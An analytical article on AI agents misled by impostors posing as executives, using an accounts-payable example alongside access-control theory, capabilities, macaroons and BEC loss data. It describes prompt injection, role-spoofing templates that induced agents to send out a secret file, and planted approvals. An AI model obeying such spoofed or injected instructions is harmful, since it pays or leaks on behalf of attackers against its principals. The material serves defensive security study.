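# AI agents as confused deputies under spoofed executive authority

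## How an AI agent comes to serve an impostor

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions that let it read a mailbox, change a record, send a file or pay a bill. Companies that use agents for office work often give them standing permission to do these things, since an agent that stopped to ask each time would save little labour. An impostor who passes as an executive can exploit that permission and get the agent to act on an order the company never gave. The agent is then a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program or agent that holds real authority and uses it for someone not entitled to that use. The impostor relies on spoofed executive authority, which is a false claim that an order or approval comes from a senior person in the organisation.

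Imagine a distributor with an accounts-payable agent. The agent reads the mailbox where invoices and instructions arrive, edits supplier records, and can pay anyone up to $250,000. An impostor, writing as the finance chief, makes three requests:

1. The new-account payment: send $48,000 to an account the company has never paid.
2. The bank-detail change: replace the account details of a supplier already on the company's list.
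3. The goods payment: pay $9,000 to a listed supplier for goods that the impostor ordered.

All of these requests fall within the agent's permissions, so neither the payment limit nor a missing access right stops them. The payment to a new account loses the money at once. The change of bank details causes a loss later, when the supplier's next genuine invoice falls due and the agent pays it into the impostor's account. The payment for goods sends an ordinary sum to a real supplier's correct bank account. Only the reason for paying is false, and the impostor collects the goods.

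Criminals used these methods on human clerks first. Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a spoofed or hijacked business account induces a payment or disclosure. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put BEC losses at $3 billion for 2025. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) says the fraud targets businesses and individuals who make legitimate transfers of funds, and that some versions also seek employees' personal data. IC3's *Business E-mail Compromise* (2016) describes two requests similar to those in the distributor's case. In one, a message from an executive's "spoofed or hacked" account tells a colleague to wire money. In the other, a message redirects a supplier's invoice payment to a fraudulent account. The notice adds that the fraudsters ask for amounts close to the firm's normal transactions. The closest parallel to the goods payment is in IC3's *Business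 Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities* (2023), which describes criminals who posed as real companies and ordered building materials, computer hardware and other goods in bulk, often on 30 or 60 days' credit. Those vendors went unpaid, whereas the distributor's agent pays the vendor and the distributor bears the loss.

### Hardy's compiler

The phrase "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of something that happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The program at fault was a compiler, which translates the code that programmers write into a form the machine can run. It went wrong in this order:

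1. The compiler lived in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare's staff wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so the compiler had to write to a statistics file in that directory.
2. To make this possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The company's billing file happened to be in SYSX too.
3. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied that.
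4. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system saw the compiler's licence and agreed.
5. The debugging output overwrote the billing file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

The compiler had the right to write to the billing file, but the user did not. The compiler should have used the user's right to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which right it was using. The confusion was therefore about whose right was in use. Nobody broke in, and every permission check returned the correct result under its rules.

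Hardy found the obvious fixes inadequate. Forbidding output to SYSX would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Forbidding the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy eventually settled on the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it in a specified way.

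"The Confused Deputy" notes that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler its licence. A company can repeat this by adding a payment tool to an agent that previously only sorted mail. The agent still sorts mail the same way, but a mistake about who is asking now costs money.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) supplied the vocabulary that later writers use. It defines a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from more than one source, and ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. It compares ambient authority to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. An agent with ambient authority has standing permission that applies to whatever it does, whoever prompted it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro shorten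 Hardy's story, giving the compiler permission to write to the billing file because it keeps the bills. They say in a footnote that the simplification leaves the point unchanged. That is true of the confusion, but their version leaves out that the compiler's permission was far wider than its job required. Tymshare needed the compiler to write to one file but let it write to a whole directory, much as the distributor needs its agent to pay suppliers but has let it pay anyone.

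Miller and colleagues trace the danger to one party granting the authority while a different party designates the resource. In the distributor's case, the company grants the agent the power to pay, and whoever writes the email names the account. The payment system checks only the agent's login, which is valid. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, calls this "confused deputy 2.0" because a crafted message can redirect the agent without violating any access control.

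Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a principal as the entity in a computer system that receives authorizations, and so the unit of accountability. The agent has its own login, so by that definition it is a principal, and the payment log will show that it paid. For agents, the more useful definition is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent should act, which here is the distributor. The payment log does not show whether the instruction came from the finance chief, who can speak for the distributor, or from the impostor, who cannot.

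### Three failures that people run together

A requester may not be who they claim to be. This is impersonation, and the remedy for it is authentication, the checking of identity.

An agent may also mistake data for an order. In prompt injection, text in the material an agent reads changes what the agent does, against its principal's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it, which doesn't require the applicant to impersonate anyone.

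Or a genuine requester, correctly identified, may get something that only the agent has a right to. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, reserve the name "confused deputy" for this case. They treat permissions as a set R of pairs, where the pair (a, b) means that a may access or influence b. A confused deputy attack occurs when

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R,

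and the agent acts for the user anyway. Their example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries. The employee is who they say they are and has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has. Hardy's compiler belongs here as well. The wider sense of the term, in which the beneficiary is anyone not entitled to the use, takes in all three failures.

For a demonstration, the security firm Quarkslab built a deliberately weak medical assistant with a tool that fetched any patient's history by number. A logged-in patient asked for someone else's record and got it. Quarkslab then added a line to the model's standing instructions limiting it to the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. But when the patient gave the assistant a research document containing a hidden instruction, it released the other record again. Both the direct request and the document worked because the tool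 never checked whether the record belonged to the logged-in patient. Once the tool made that check, the document attack failed too, even with the weaker instructions restored.

Quarkslab concludes that the confused deputy is an authorization problem and has little to do with AI. That is fair for its own case, but the repair depends on knowing whose session it is. The distributor's agent works through a shared mailbox under the company's login, so the sender has no session of their own to check. Even if the company added a check on the sender's rights, it would pass if the agent had already accepted the impostor as the finance chief, because the finance chief may order payments. Identification alone, even if perfect, would not stop the employee who wants the salaries. Bucci and colleagues make the general point that knowing who is acting does not settle whether they should be acting.

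What the principal told the agent beforehand can also determine whether the same email is a case of impersonation or of prompt injection. If the distributor has told its agent to carry out instructions that the finance chief sends by email, the mailbox is a proper channel for orders, and the impostor's message is a case of impersonation. If the distributor has told the agent only to extract invoices from the mailbox, any order found there is data, and obeying it is a case of prompt injection.

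Siu and colleagues build their framework around this dependence on context, and it handles many cases well. If a recipe on a website tells a cooking agent to set the oven to 350°F, the instruction comes from an outsider, but they do not count it as an attack because following it serves the user's task. They count an instruction in outside material, such as a web page or an email, as indirect prompt injection only if its source is unauthenticated and the resulting action does not serve the task. The framework handles invoices less well. The formula that combines their conditions accepts an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, and it separately requires that the action serve the task, so the condition on sources can never fail by itself. Yet in their own example of a source failure, text on a recipe page tells a shopping agent which stored payment method to use, and the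 purchase does serve the task. The distributor's problem is more like this example than the oven one. Paying a supplier $9,000 is an accounts-payable agent's job, and whether the payment is fraudulent depends on who ordered the goods and who approved the bill.

### How the false order arrives

The easiest method is to register a lookalike of the company's domain and write under a real executive's name. IC3's 2023 notice lists the usual alterations, such as a hyphen in place of a letter, or an added word like "group" or "engineering". An agent that relies on the display name will miss the false address, which software would catch by comparing the full address with a list of known ones.

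An impostor who writes from the finance chief's real mailbox is harder to detect, because the address is right and the email passes any test of the domain. Nothing in the email shows that someone else wrote it. In 2016, IC3 advised human staff to confirm transfers by telephone, using a number they already had rather than one given in the email. This is out-of-band verification, which means confirming an order through a channel that the requester did not choose and does not control.

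A false claim of executive approval can also appear inside a document or tool result, such as a note on an invoice, a comment in a purchasing record, or a summary from another agent. The attacker then doesn't have to impersonate the finance chief. The invoice can come openly from an outside address, and an agent looking for evidence of approval will find it in the note. The planted approval can be a false statement of fact rather than an order, so even an agent that perfectly separated data from orders would read it as data and might pay.

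Any of the three requests can arrive by any of these routes. The request to change bank details, for instance, could come from a lookalike address, from the finance chief's own account, or in a supplier's letter stating that the finance chief has agreed to the new details.

### Orders and data in one stream

Human clerks fall for these frauds too, but language models have an additional weakness. A model receives its standing instructions, the user's request, the emails it has opened and the output of its tools as a single sequence of text, and predicts what comes next. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never treats the data as a command. A model has no such separation,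 so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers can mitigate the flaw in a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it causes.

Developers put tags around each stretch of a model's input to label it as system instructions, a user message, tool output and so on, and they train the model to give some labels more weight than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect the model's internal representation of text. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify from a model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. The training set used identical passages in different tags, so the probes could learn nothing from the wording. The researchers then wrapped real user messages from 200 conversations in tool tags, which is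 roughly the situation of a command hidden in an email. In the four open models they examined, wording outweighed the tags: the probes still assigned the text a 76 to 88 percent probability of being a user message, and never more than a 20 percent probability of being tool output.

Simply claiming that text comes from the user can have a similar effect. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around one fixed command to send out a secret file, hid them in web pages, and had an agent summarise the pages. They ranked the templates by how strongly the command registered as the user's, and every template in the top 5 percent declared that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent out the file 2 percent of the time when the command registered least as the user's and 70 percent of the time when it registered most. This is prompt injection by role spoofing, in which the model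 mistakes outside text for a message from its user.

The probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the templates claimed to come from "the user" rather than a named executive, so applying these results to spoofed executive authority is an inference. Models also don't obey every hidden command. In another of the paper's tests, where a web page carried an ordinary fake user command, all but one of the models sent out the file in at most 2 percent of trials; the exception did so in 26 percent. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to models recognising familiar attacks rather than reliably identifying who is speaking. If that is right, the resistance should protect the distributor less than it protects a company guarding a file of passwords, because a request to pay a supplier looks less like an attack than a request to upload secrets does.

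Better labels would still leave part of the problem unsolved. A tag that marks text as the contents of an email doesn't establish that the finance chief sent it, and the finance chief's real instructions reach the agent through the same mailbox with the same tag.

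## What access-control theory says about ambient authority and capabilities

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with which users and programs may do what to which resources. Its standard model is the access matrix, which Butler Lampson described in 1971. The matrix has a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each resource, and in each cell the kinds of access that the subject has to the resource. A computer can store the matrix by column, keeping with each resource an access control list (ACL) of the subjects that may use it, or by row, giving each subject a list of the capabilities it holds. The distributor's payment system uses an ACL that includes the agent's login, so it accepts any payment up to $250,000 from that login. The capability approach goes back at least to a 1966 design by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, which Miller and colleagues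 class as a pure capability system.

Miller and colleagues call it a myth that ACLs and capabilities are equivalent, a view many researchers held because the matrix's rows and columns contain the same cells. The matrix records who may do what at one moment, but it leaves out how a program refers to a resource. In an ACL system, a program uses a name that anyone can write down, such as a filename or an account number, and the system separately checks whether the program may use the resource. A capability both identifies the resource and carries the right to use it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no ACL system can have it, because an ACL keeps the right with the resource, so the program needs some other way to name it.

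A program has no ambient authority when naming a resource also selects the right it will use. In a halfway design, rights resemble keys that the program must present, but each key is separate from the name of the resource it opens. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries every key it holds can still become a confused deputy. An AI agent that holds several access tokens and uses whichever one the payment system accepts would be doing the same.

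The two designs also differ in how finely they divide subjects. Administrators have to keep ACLs up to date, so they prefer a short, stable list of subjects, which in practice means user accounts. Capability systems treat each running copy of a program as a separate subject. This matters for Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the rights its task requires. The distributor's agent has one login, so it has the same power to pay when sorting newsletters as when settling invoices. With capabilities, the run that sorts newsletters could start with no right to pay.

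*ACLs Don't* (Tyler Close, 2009) argues that ACLs cannot make correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because information needed for the decision is lost as messages pass between them. One example is cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, such as a bank. The browser automatically attaches the visitor's login. The bank finds the login valid and has no record that the hostile page composed the request. In the distributor's case, the impostor corresponds to the hostile page and the agent corresponds to the browser.

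### Passing the right along with the name

Hardy's repair for the compiler that overwrote its owner's billing file works as follows:

1. The company gives the compiler a capability to the statistics file and no general licence over the directory.
2. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it.
3. The compiler writes the statistics with the company's capability and the debugging output with the user's.

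A user who has no right to the billing file has no capability to pass, so the attack can't start. The compiler no longer handles filenames and has no checks to perform. The repair both takes away the compiler's excessive power over the directory and makes the user supply the right along with the request. Ordinary Unix systems already have file descriptors, which are handles to files that one program has opened and can pass to another. Miller and colleagues consider them nearly equivalent to capabilities.

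Hardy also warns that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. A distributor would have this problem if it issued capabilities for payments but left the agent's old login working, since an impostor could get the agent to pay through the login.

### The shared-rights rule

A cheaper remedy keeps the access lists and limits the deputy to the rights that it shares with its requester. It follows directly from the definition of a confused deputy attack by Siu and colleagues, who locate the fault in the agent's use of its own elevated permissions where it should have used the user's. If P(x) is the set of actions that x may take, the agent should do only what lies in

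P(requester) ∩ P(agent).

The employee who wanted everyone's salaries would then get nothing.

Programming systems have used this rule for decades. *Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) describes stack inspection, the version built into Java and Microsoft's Common Language Runtime. The system assigns each piece of code a maximum set of rights, usually based on where the code came from. When one piece calls another, the rights in force are those shared by every piece in the current chain of calls. A trusted piece can explicitly restore rights removed this way, which Abadi and Fournet call dangerous without adequate checking.

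They also found that stack inspection doesn't account for the influence of code that has returned its result and left the chain. Suppose a trusted program calls an untrusted routine, gets back a filename and then deletes that file. Stack inspection allows the deletion because only trusted code is in the chain at that moment. Abadi and Fournet proposed intersecting the rights of all code that has run so far, including code that has returned.

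An agent that reads an email and later makes a payment has the same gap. A check at the time of payment would cover the agent and whoever started it, but not the sender of the email that prompted the payment. Abadi and Fournet's repair would limit the agent to rights that the sender also holds. Outside suppliers have no right to make payments from the distributor's account, so after reading a single invoice, the agent could not pay anybody. The distributor would have to restore the right to pay after some further check, and the distributor's safety would then depend on that check.

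One obvious check is whether the finance chief ordered the payment. Here impersonation defeats the rule, because a computer can apply it only to the person it takes the requester to be:

P(supposed requester) ∩ P(agent).

The finance chief may order any payment that the agent may make, so P(agent) is a subset of P(finance chief) and their intersection is P(agent). The rule therefore removes none of the agent's permissions. If the impostor had posed as a warehouse clerk with no authority over payments, the same rule would have stopped all three requests. The rule protects less as the seniority of the impersonated person rises, and business email compromise impostors tend to imitate senior people.

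Siu and colleagues' definition requires the user to belong to the set of authenticated sources, and they state that their framework assumes working authentication. They leave open how rights should carry over when one agent delegates part of a task to another.

The shared-rights rule has a second weakness that remains even with perfect authentication. In a 2009 message to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, Mark Miller gave two conditions for avoiding confused deputies. A request should use only permissions that the requester has, and only those that the requester chose to include. The rule meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose the real finance chief forwards an invoice and tells the agent to pay it, without noticing that someone has altered the account number. The rule allows the payment because the finance chief has the right to pay any account, even though the finance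 chief never chose to pay this one.

### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

It is tempting to conclude that capabilities solve the problem. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, tested that belief by building a small formal programming language and defining exactly what it means for a program to be safe. They consider the memory locations that an attacker would like to change. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for each such location, at least one of these holds:

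- The final value is the same whatever the attacker does.
- The attacker could have written that final value there directly, without the deputy.

Capabilities pass this test in cases like Hardy's, where the attacker tells the deputy which location to write to. Rajani and colleagues call this explicit designation. The attacker can't hand over a capability they don't have, so the attack fails.

Rajani and colleagues then give three programs in which capabilities fail. In the simplest, the deputy copies a value from an attacker-controlled location into a protected one. The attacker fully controls the value but has no influence over where it goes, which they compare to an attack on a database through a web server. In another, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location depending on a true-or-false flag that the attacker sets. In the last, a capability to a protected location is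 already in memory when the program starts, and the deputy picks it up and uses it to write the attacker's value there. In all three, the deputy legitimately has the capability, and the attacker influences only how the deputy uses it.

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every attack if neither the deputy's code nor the initial memory contains a capability to write to any protected location that the attacker wants to change. They concede that this condition makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. In the distributor's case, an accounts-payable agent that met the condition would have no right to make payments.

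Their alternative is to track provenance by labelling each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it, and to refuse to write a value with a low label to a protected location. If the labels also reflect influence through branches in the program, as with the true-or-false flag, this stops every attack in their model without needing the strict condition. It also stops some harmless programs, and it would stop the distributor's agent altogether, because an outside supplier's invoice sets the amount of nearly every payment.

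To allow for such cases, Rajani and colleagues let a programmer mark a section of code as endorsed, meaning that the deputy acts on an outsider's data on purpose. Their example is a compiler that calculates a customer's bill from the program the customer submitted. Their safety definition does not cover endorsed sections. Most of an accounts-payable agent's work would have to be endorsed, so the proof gives the distributor little assurance about the payments it most needs to make.

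### Attenuation, expiry and revocation

If an agent must hold some power to pay, the distributor can limit that power through attenuation, which means passing on a narrower right than the one held. One example is the macaroon, a credential for online services that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Macaroons*. It is a bearer credential, so anyone who has it can use it. It carries conditions, called caveats, and any holder can add more but cannot remove any.

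The trick relies on a keyed digest (HMAC), a short code that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce the right code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. Suppose the distributor wants its agent to be able to pay listed suppliers, at most $10,000 at a time, for one week. The payment system has a secret key K, picks a random identifier, and calculates:

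- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "operation is pay")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "payee is on Monday's supplier list")
- s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "amount is at most $10,000")
- s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "time is before next Monday, 9 a.m.")

Each code is the key for the next. The agent receives the identifier, the four caveats and s₄, but none of the earlier codes. To remove the time limit it would need s₃, which it can't recover from s₄. It can, however, add caveats without contacting the payment system. If it delegates one invoice to a second agent, it can calculate s₅ = HMAC(s₄, "payee is supplier 212") and pass on a macaroon that authorizes payment only to that supplier. When the payment system receives a request with a macaroon, it recalculates the chain from K, confirms that the final code matches, and tests every caveat against the proposed payment. Adding the caveat "amount is at most $50,000" would not raise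 the limit, because the $10,000 caveat must still hold.

A payment system that checks each payment separately does not limit their total. Under the four caveats above, the agent could make fifty payments of $9,000 in a week, for a total of $450,000, which is more than the largest single payment its old login allowed. To prevent this, the payment system would have to keep a running total, and the distributor would have to add a caveat that limits it.

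Expiry in this scheme is another caveat. Revocation, meaning the withdrawal of a right before it expires, takes more work. Miller and colleagues describe a method from 1974 in which the owner hands out a capability to a forwarder, a small program that relays requests to the resource, instead of the real capability. If the owner switches the forwarder off, everyone who received access through it loses that access, including people the owner has never heard of. Birgisson and colleagues list other approaches, such as credentials that last only seconds or a list of cancelled credentials that the service checks on each request. Where agents delegate to other agents, revocation also has to reach the delegates. In *DelegateGuard* by Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), a design for passing capabilities between AI agents, revoking one capability disables every capability derived from it, so that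 a worker agent that resumes late can't continue a cancelled task.

A macaroon can leak because it is only a string of data. If an agent's macaroon were in the text that its model reads, the agent could be induced to send it to an outsider, who could then make payments within the macaroon's limits. Birgisson and colleagues allow for caveats that tie a macaroon to a network address or require the user to prove possession of a key. Miller and colleagues favour stricter capability systems, in which the operating system or programming language distinguishes capabilities from ordinary data, and a program can pass a capability only to another program that it already has a capability to reach.

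### The three requests under each design

The table compares what happens to the impostor's requests when the agent believes the impostor is the finance chief. In the last column, the agent has only the rights that the week-long macaroon grants.

| Request | Standing permission | Shared-rights rule | Week-long capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-account payment, $48,000 | Goes through | Goes through | Fails: payee not listed, amount too high |
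| Bank-detail change | Goes through | Goes through | Fails: no right to edit records |
| Goods payment, $9,000 | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through |

The capability blocks the payment to the new account however convincing the email is, because the payment system checks the caveats without reading the email. It also stops the agent from paying a genuine new supplier or a genuine bill for $12,000, so someone has to handle those payments separately.

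The result for the bank-detail change depends on the agent having no capability to edit supplier records, but the distributor originally gave its agent that job. If the distributor issued a capability for it, the impostor could exploit that capability as Rajani and colleagues' first program illustrates. The agent would legitimately hold the right to write to the supplier's record, and the impostor would supply the new bank details. Moving the job to a human clerk removes the agent's part in the fraud, but the same email could still deceive the clerk.

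An agent with a valid capability can still pay an impostor if a clerk has been deceived into changing a supplier's account number. If the payment system looks up the number at the time of payment, the agent will send the next genuine payment to the impostor's account without breaking any caveat. The distributor could avoid this by having Monday's list set the account numbers as well as the names. A change would then take effect only with the following week's capability, which leaves a few days to check it with the supplier.

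The goods payment satisfies every caveat. It is in-scope misuse, a harmful action within the rights the agent was validly given. Lowering the limit to $5,000 would block it, but would also block every honest bill between $5,000 and $10,000. A separate capability for each invoice would be more precise, but the issuer would have to decide whether each invoice was genuine, which is the decision the agent got wrong.

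Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a similar limit for data leaks. If a monitor checks only capabilities, and not the content or quantity of what an agent sends, it cannot prevent a leak to an authorized destination that outsiders can see.

### Who issues the capability

A capability can't be forged, but a genuine issuer can still issue one for a bad reason. In the pure theory, a program gets a capability only by creating the resource or by receiving the capability from someone who already has it. At the start of that chain, a person or a program has to turn a business decision into a capability.

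In DelegateGuard, a component called the trusted adapter converts the user's task into a first capability. Tran-Truong and colleagues say their guarantee is conditional on this adapter. The system prevents agents from exceeding the first grant, but it doesn't work out what the user intended or repair a grant that was too broad. The failures they list include a user confirming the wrong destination for data.

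The distributor's worst choice of issuer would be software that reads the same mailbox as the agent and issues capabilities on emailed instructions. The impostor would email the issuer, receive a valid capability for $48,000, and have the agent use it. The issuer would then be the confused deputy. Letting the agent request wider capabilities whenever a task needs them has a similar flaw if the issuer relies on the agent's explanation for the request.

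A better issuer is a person who logs in to the payment system and sets the week's limits there. The impostor can't set them by sending an email, even from the finance chief's real mailbox, as long as access to that mailbox isn't enough to reset the payment system's password. The impostor can still write to the issuer and ask for a wider limit or a new name on the supplier list, which is ordinary business email compromise. But the company now has to protect one decision a week instead of one for every email, so it can practically confirm that decision by telephone.

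Delegating a right doesn't create new ways to misuse it, as long as each step only narrows the right. The first agent can pass its macaroon to any number of others, and all of them can make the goods payment, but none can pay an unlisted supplier.

### True and false approvals

Everything described so far leaves some decisions to the judgement of an agent or an issuer. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that no fixed policy can get all such decisions right. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, including norms about who sends the information, who receives it and on what conditions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory to actions. One of their examples is an emailed request for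 a travel refund, with a statement that the department head has approved it. Like a false note of approval on an invoice, the email contains no command for a filter to find.

Their informal argument is that an attacker can falsely assert any condition that would make an action appropriate. An agent that cannot check receives the same words whether the claim is true or false. If it accepts such claims, it will carry out some attacks, and if it rejects them, it will block some legitimate requests. They add that an attacker can also influence the agent's judgement of what would serve its user, for example by saying that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave.

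An appendix formalizes this as a short theorem. It considers two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which paying is appropriate and one staged by an attacker. The agent must therefore pay with the same probability, p, in both. Its chance of error is p in the attack and 1 − p in the legitimate case. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50 percent or more. A more capable model would do no better, because the theorem doesn't depend on how the agent reasons.

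The theorem is correct, but it does not account for how often each situation occurs or how much harm each error does. Suppose one in 500 emailed approvals for a $9,000 payment is false. An agent that always paid would lose an average of $18 per request, while an agent that never paid would delay 499 genuine requests for every fraud it prevented. A company might reasonably prefer the loss, but it could not count on the rate staying at one in 500, because impostors would learn that the agent always pays.

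A stronger reply is that the company can verify approvals outside the message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that this works where it is available, since a trusted verifier that correctly tells the agent whether the action is appropriate would remove the ambiguity. Their theorem applies only if the two situations look identical to the agent, and they don't prove that every deployment has such a pair. They answer that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them.

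That answer is convincing for an agent that handles general correspondence, where a reply may be right or wrong for many reasons, but it is weaker for payments. Macaroons allow a third-party caveat, which requires fresh proof from a separate service before the credential works. The distributor could require proof from an approval service, with its own login, that the finance chief had approved this payee and this amount. The impostor could not produce that proof by inventing context, and the payment system would not have to judge whether the story was plausible.

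The trade-off remains, since a genuine emailed approval would now also fail until the finance chief confirmed it through the service. But the downside is now a delay and some of the finance chief's time, rather than lost money or refused work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian direct their conclusion at fully autonomous agents, which excludes an agent that waits for a person's confirmation.

How much this helps depends on what the service verifies. The theorem's exception requires proof that a payment is appropriate, and proof that the finance chief approved it does not establish that. The difference may be small for the new-account payment, because the real finance chief would probably not recognise the request. But the finance chief might well approve the goods payment, since it would show a familiar supplier, the correct account and an ordinary sum. The agent could not then tell a sound approval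 from a mistaken one, and the theorem would apply again.

The distributor needs evidence about the goods to tell those two cases apart. A record from its own warehouse showing that they arrived would be enough, since the impostor had them delivered somewhere else. For services, or for goods that the distributor pays for in advance, no such record exists when the bill is due.

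## What loss data on business email compromise show

The FBI and UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, count payments obtained by deceiving people, but neither separately counts payments that impostors obtained from AI agents. Their figures are the best available guide to what spoofed executive authority costs and which controls reduce losses. They are much less useful for estimating how often staff refuse a false order, because most refusals leave no record.

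### Reported losses in the United States

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025, with losses of $3,046,598,558. Only investment fraud cost more. The means in the table are the losses divided by the complaints.

| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Mean per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
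| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Complaints rose by 16 percent in 2025 and losses by 10 percent. From 2023 to 2025, losses rose by only 3 percent, before adjusting for inflation. BEC is therefore a large and persistent cost, but reports to the FBI do not show it accelerating like investment fraud, where losses nearly doubled over the same period.

The mean is a rough guide to a typical loss, and the FBI gives no median. A few very large transfers can raise the mean, while small losses lower it, since the FBI asks victims to file a complaint whatever amount they lost. The $48,000 that the impostor wants the distributor's agent to send to a new account is well under half the 2025 mean.

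The FBI's definition of BEC includes fraud against individuals as well as companies. One of the report's cases is an elderly home buyer in Missouri who received false wire instructions for more than $1.3 million that appeared to come from a title company. People aged 60 and over filed 4,566 of the 2025 complaints and reported $568 million in losses, though some of them filed on behalf of a business. The $3.05 billion total therefore overstates company losses by including individuals, but it also omits losses that companies reported only to their bank or insurer, or to nobody. The size of both errors is unknown.

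Wire transfers and ACH, the American network for batches of bank payments, made up 86 percent of the transactions that BEC complainants reported. An accounts-payable agent with access to a company's bank account can therefore make the types of payment most often reported in these frauds.

The FBI attaches an "AI Related" label to any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence. In 2025 it applied the label to 135 BEC complaints with losses of $30.3 million, about 1 percent of BEC losses. The mean loss in these complaints was $224,000, but with so few cases, a handful of large losses could have raised the mean. The 1 percent probably understates criminals' use of AI, since a victim cannot tell whether a model wrote a fluent email. The FBI similarly thinks many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved. The FBI also applies the label regardless of who used the AI.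 A company whose payment agent obeyed an impostor would get the same label as a company whose clerk heard a cloned voice, so the figure is not a count of deceived agents.

### False executives and false suppliers

The FBI does not divide BEC losses by whom the criminal impersonated. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* comes closer by separating CEO fraud from invoice and mandate fraud. In CEO fraud, the criminal impersonates the chief executive or another senior official of the victim's organisation to obtain an urgent payment. In invoice and mandate fraud, the victim means to pay a legitimate payee, but the criminal persuades them to send the money to a different account.

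| United Kingdom, 2025 | CEO fraud | Invoice and mandate fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 197 | 2,305 |
| Losses | £5.6 million | £41.3 million |
| Average loss per case | £28,000 | £18,000 |
| Share of losses returned | 20% | 48% |
| Cases on business accounts | 171 | 1,217 |
| Losses on business accounts | £4.8 million | £28.0 million |
| Share returned on business accounts | 23% | 38% |

False suppliers cost British businesses almost six times as much as false executives did, so a company that prepared its agent only for messages from a supposed finance chief would be guarding against the smaller threat. The two categories overlap, however. UK Finance notes that the false executive commonly asks for a payment to a new account or a change to payment details, which are the first two requests in the distributor's case. An email in which a false finance chief tells a clerk to change a supplier's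 account number fits both definitions.

The goods payment fits neither. UK Finance counts payments that reach a fraudster, but this payee is a real supplier, so the distributor's bank would have no fraudulent payee to report. The statistics therefore don't show how common this third kind of request is.

UK Finance counts a case only if somebody lost money, and it counts defrauded accounts rather than victims. Its two categories add up to £46.9 million, far below the American total even after allowing for the size of the two economies. Part of the gap must come from method, since UK Finance collects its figures from member banks, while the FBI relies on victims' complaints and uses a broader definition. Neither the mean loss nor the total from one country can be applied directly to the other.

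Surveys include some of the attempts that loss figures leave out. In January 2026 the Association for Financial Professionals, an American body, surveyed 465 corporate treasury staff about the previous year. AFP (2026) reports that BEC affected 74 percent of organisations, up from 63 percent in 2024. In the report's text this is a share of all organisations, but in the chart label it is a share of those that had experienced payments fraud. Since 76 percent had experienced attempted or actual fraud, the chart's version would mean that BEC affected about 56 percent of all respondents. The rise could be real on either reading, but the level is uncertain.

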